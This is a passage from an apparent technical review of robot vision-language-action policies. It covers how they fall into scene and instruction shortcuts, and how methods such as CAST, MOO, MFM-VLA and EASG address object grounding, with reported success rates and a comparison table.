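The left side is how much information the instruction adds about the action once the image is known. If the four instructions lead to four different commands, the right side is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The earlier bound only sets a maximum on the penalty for ignoring the instruction, while this one sets a minimum. It applies only at the branching points, because before a branch the new instruction goes with the same movement as the old one.

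Glossop and colleagues tested the driving policy on 27 instructions in three environments. It outperformed policies trained without the extra labels by 27%, with about double their success rate. They also report a 27% gain for a robot arm picking and placing objects with distractors on the table.

In the butter example, CAST could add the instruction "put the milk in the basket" to the recordings from the first table. The table would no longer determine the task, so a policy that relied on the scene alone would make errors in training. The milk would also appear in two places, at B on this table and at C on the other. But CAST never changes the images, so the butter would still always stand at A. A policy could also learn to associate "milk" with B at one table and C at the other. Removing the instruction shortcut requires images in which the object itself has moved, like the edited fruit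 images that Xing and colleagues made.

The new labels can also be wrong, since they depend on how the VLM interprets the scene. Each new ending lasts only one chunk of movement, with no images of what the camera would have seen next. A few centimetres of movement towards the milk may teach an arm which direction to move first, but not how to grasp the carton.

### Hiding the name from the policy

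A policy can't associate the word "butter" with a place if it never receives the word. *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models* (Stone, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes MOO, an early system of this kind, which gives the object's name to a frozen object detector instead. The detector finds the object in the first camera image, and the system marks the centre of its bounding box with a single pixel in an extra image channel. The robot policy receives the camera images, this mark and only the verb from the instruction, for example "pick". A second object, such as one that the first should be moved near, gets a fainter mark.

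Because the detector stays frozen, robot training can't damage its grounding. The name also can't affect the action directly, which rules out the instruction shortcut in its usual form. The scene shortcut remains possible. If the butter is always at A during training, the mark is too, so a policy could ignore the mark and learn to reach for A whenever the instruction at this table is "pick". Stone and colleagues trained on 106 objects, which makes the mark more useful for choosing the action. In 1,472 trials on a real robot, MOO did much better with objects absent from the demonstrations than earlier methods that received the full instruction.

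The system depends on the detector being right. Stone and colleagues train the policy with the detector's actual output so it can learn to tolerate some errors, but if the mark is on the milk, the policy has no other information that the user wants the butter. The detector runs only once per attempt to keep control fast enough, so the policy has to follow the object by itself if it moves later. The instructions also have to fit one of five templates, which would leave out many everyday requests.

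### Guiding the arm and leaving the grasp to the policy

In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first measured which parts of a task a VLA needs help with. They ran each policy on LIBERO's Object scenes, once with a request for a new object and once with an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT lifted the scene's usual target in 94% of attempts with the new request and 90% with the empty instruction, and it never lifted the newly requested object. In 96% of paired runs, it lifted the same object first under both instructions, which fits the scene shortcut seen in other tests of this model.

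A simple controller, using true positions from the simulator, then took over parts of the movement. When it brought the open gripper above the requested object, π0.5's rate of lifting that object rose from 42.3% to 93.1% after a change in positions, and from 40.0% to 91.5% after a change of request. The policy's grasping skill was therefore largely intact, and it mostly failed by going to the wrong place. This doesn't show whether its grounding was lost or overridden, because the controller supplied the object's location and would have helped in either case.

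π0.5 often failed a task even after lifting the right object. When the controller helped only with reaching, the policy completed 42.3% of the tasks with changed positions. Success rose to 68.5% when the controller carried the object to its destination as well, so the policy also had trouble finding the right place to put things. Help with lowering the object added only three more percentage points.

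Zheng and colleagues built a system on these results, MFM-VLA, which replaces the simulator's positions with estimates from GPT-6 Astra. The model marks the object and its destination in images from two cameras. Each mark defines a line of sight from its camera, and the system estimates the position as the point midway between the two lines where they pass closest. A controller then moves the hand above the object, the VLA grasps and lifts it, the controller carries it, and the VLA puts it down. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 to recover from unfamiliar positions and to follow text describing how far the hand is from its target.

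On LIBERO-PRO, success in tests with changed positions rose from 22.2% to 47.5%, and success in tests with changed tasks rose from 25.2% to 52.6%. Success rose by 30.9 points on real chemistry tasks but by only 3.6 on RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks for a mobile robot. The 47.5% is well below the 68.5% that π0.5 reached with true positions. Location errors probably contribute to this gap, but it isn't a direct measure of them because the two figures come from different sets of attempts.

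Assistance can disrupt tasks that the VLA already does well, so a router decides when to use it. Zheng and colleagues ran each task or group of tasks with and without assistance and locked in the better option before the main test. LIBERO-PRO groups its tasks by the kind of change, so the router can be set in advance to use assistance when objects have moved. A robot in a kitchen wouldn't have that information in advance. If the VLA handled the butter well during calibration, the router would leave the task to the VLA even after someone moved the butter, and the VLA would again rely on both shortcuts.

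Even when the assistance is on, it covers only movement through free space, and the VLA still does everything that involves contact. Zheng and colleagues raised overall success on LIBERO-PRO from 69.8% to 84.4% by adding coded controllers for operations the VLA couldn't manage. They report that large multimodal models are too slow and unreliable for fine control, so the system consults GPT-6 Astra only occasionally.

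### Acting without demonstrations

In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary VLM control the arm by itself. Their method, EASG, draws the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's image and gives the VLM the distance to the nearest surface. The VLM then writes a movement as text, with a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation and a gripper setting. A fixed geometric calculation converts this text into joint commands, the arm moves, and the VLM gets a new image.

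The table compares a 27-billion-parameter VLM with no robot training to π0.5 fine-tuned on 10, 30 or 50 demonstrations of each task. All the tests used a real robot arm. Without demonstrations, the VLM cannot learn where the butter usually is in this setup, so neither shortcut can develop.

| Task | EASG, no demonstrations | π0.5, 10 | π0.5, 30 | π0.5, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cucumber | 93.3% | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |
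| Pick up the block | 90.0% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Put the banana on the plate | 66.7% | 30.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Close the laptop | 100% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Push the drawer closed | 93.3% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Fold the towel | 33.3% | 0% | 30.0% | 80.0% |

EASG roughly matches π0.5 with 30 demonstrations. Closing a laptop is little evidence of visual grounding, but the VLM has to find a cucumber or a banana to pick it up without any practice. The untrained VLM generally failed at contact-rich and longer tasks, such as folding a T-shirt, opening a laptop, putting a ring on a peg, and opening a drawer and putting something in it. The method also needs a depth camera and careful calibration, and the VLM has to write more than fifty characters for every small movement, which limits how quickly it can react.

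Yi and colleagues improve performance on the harder tasks by fine-tuning the VLM on demonstrations in the same text format. That training uses ordinary next-token prediction, so this VLM could learn a shortcut from fifty recordings with the butter at A, just as any other policy could.
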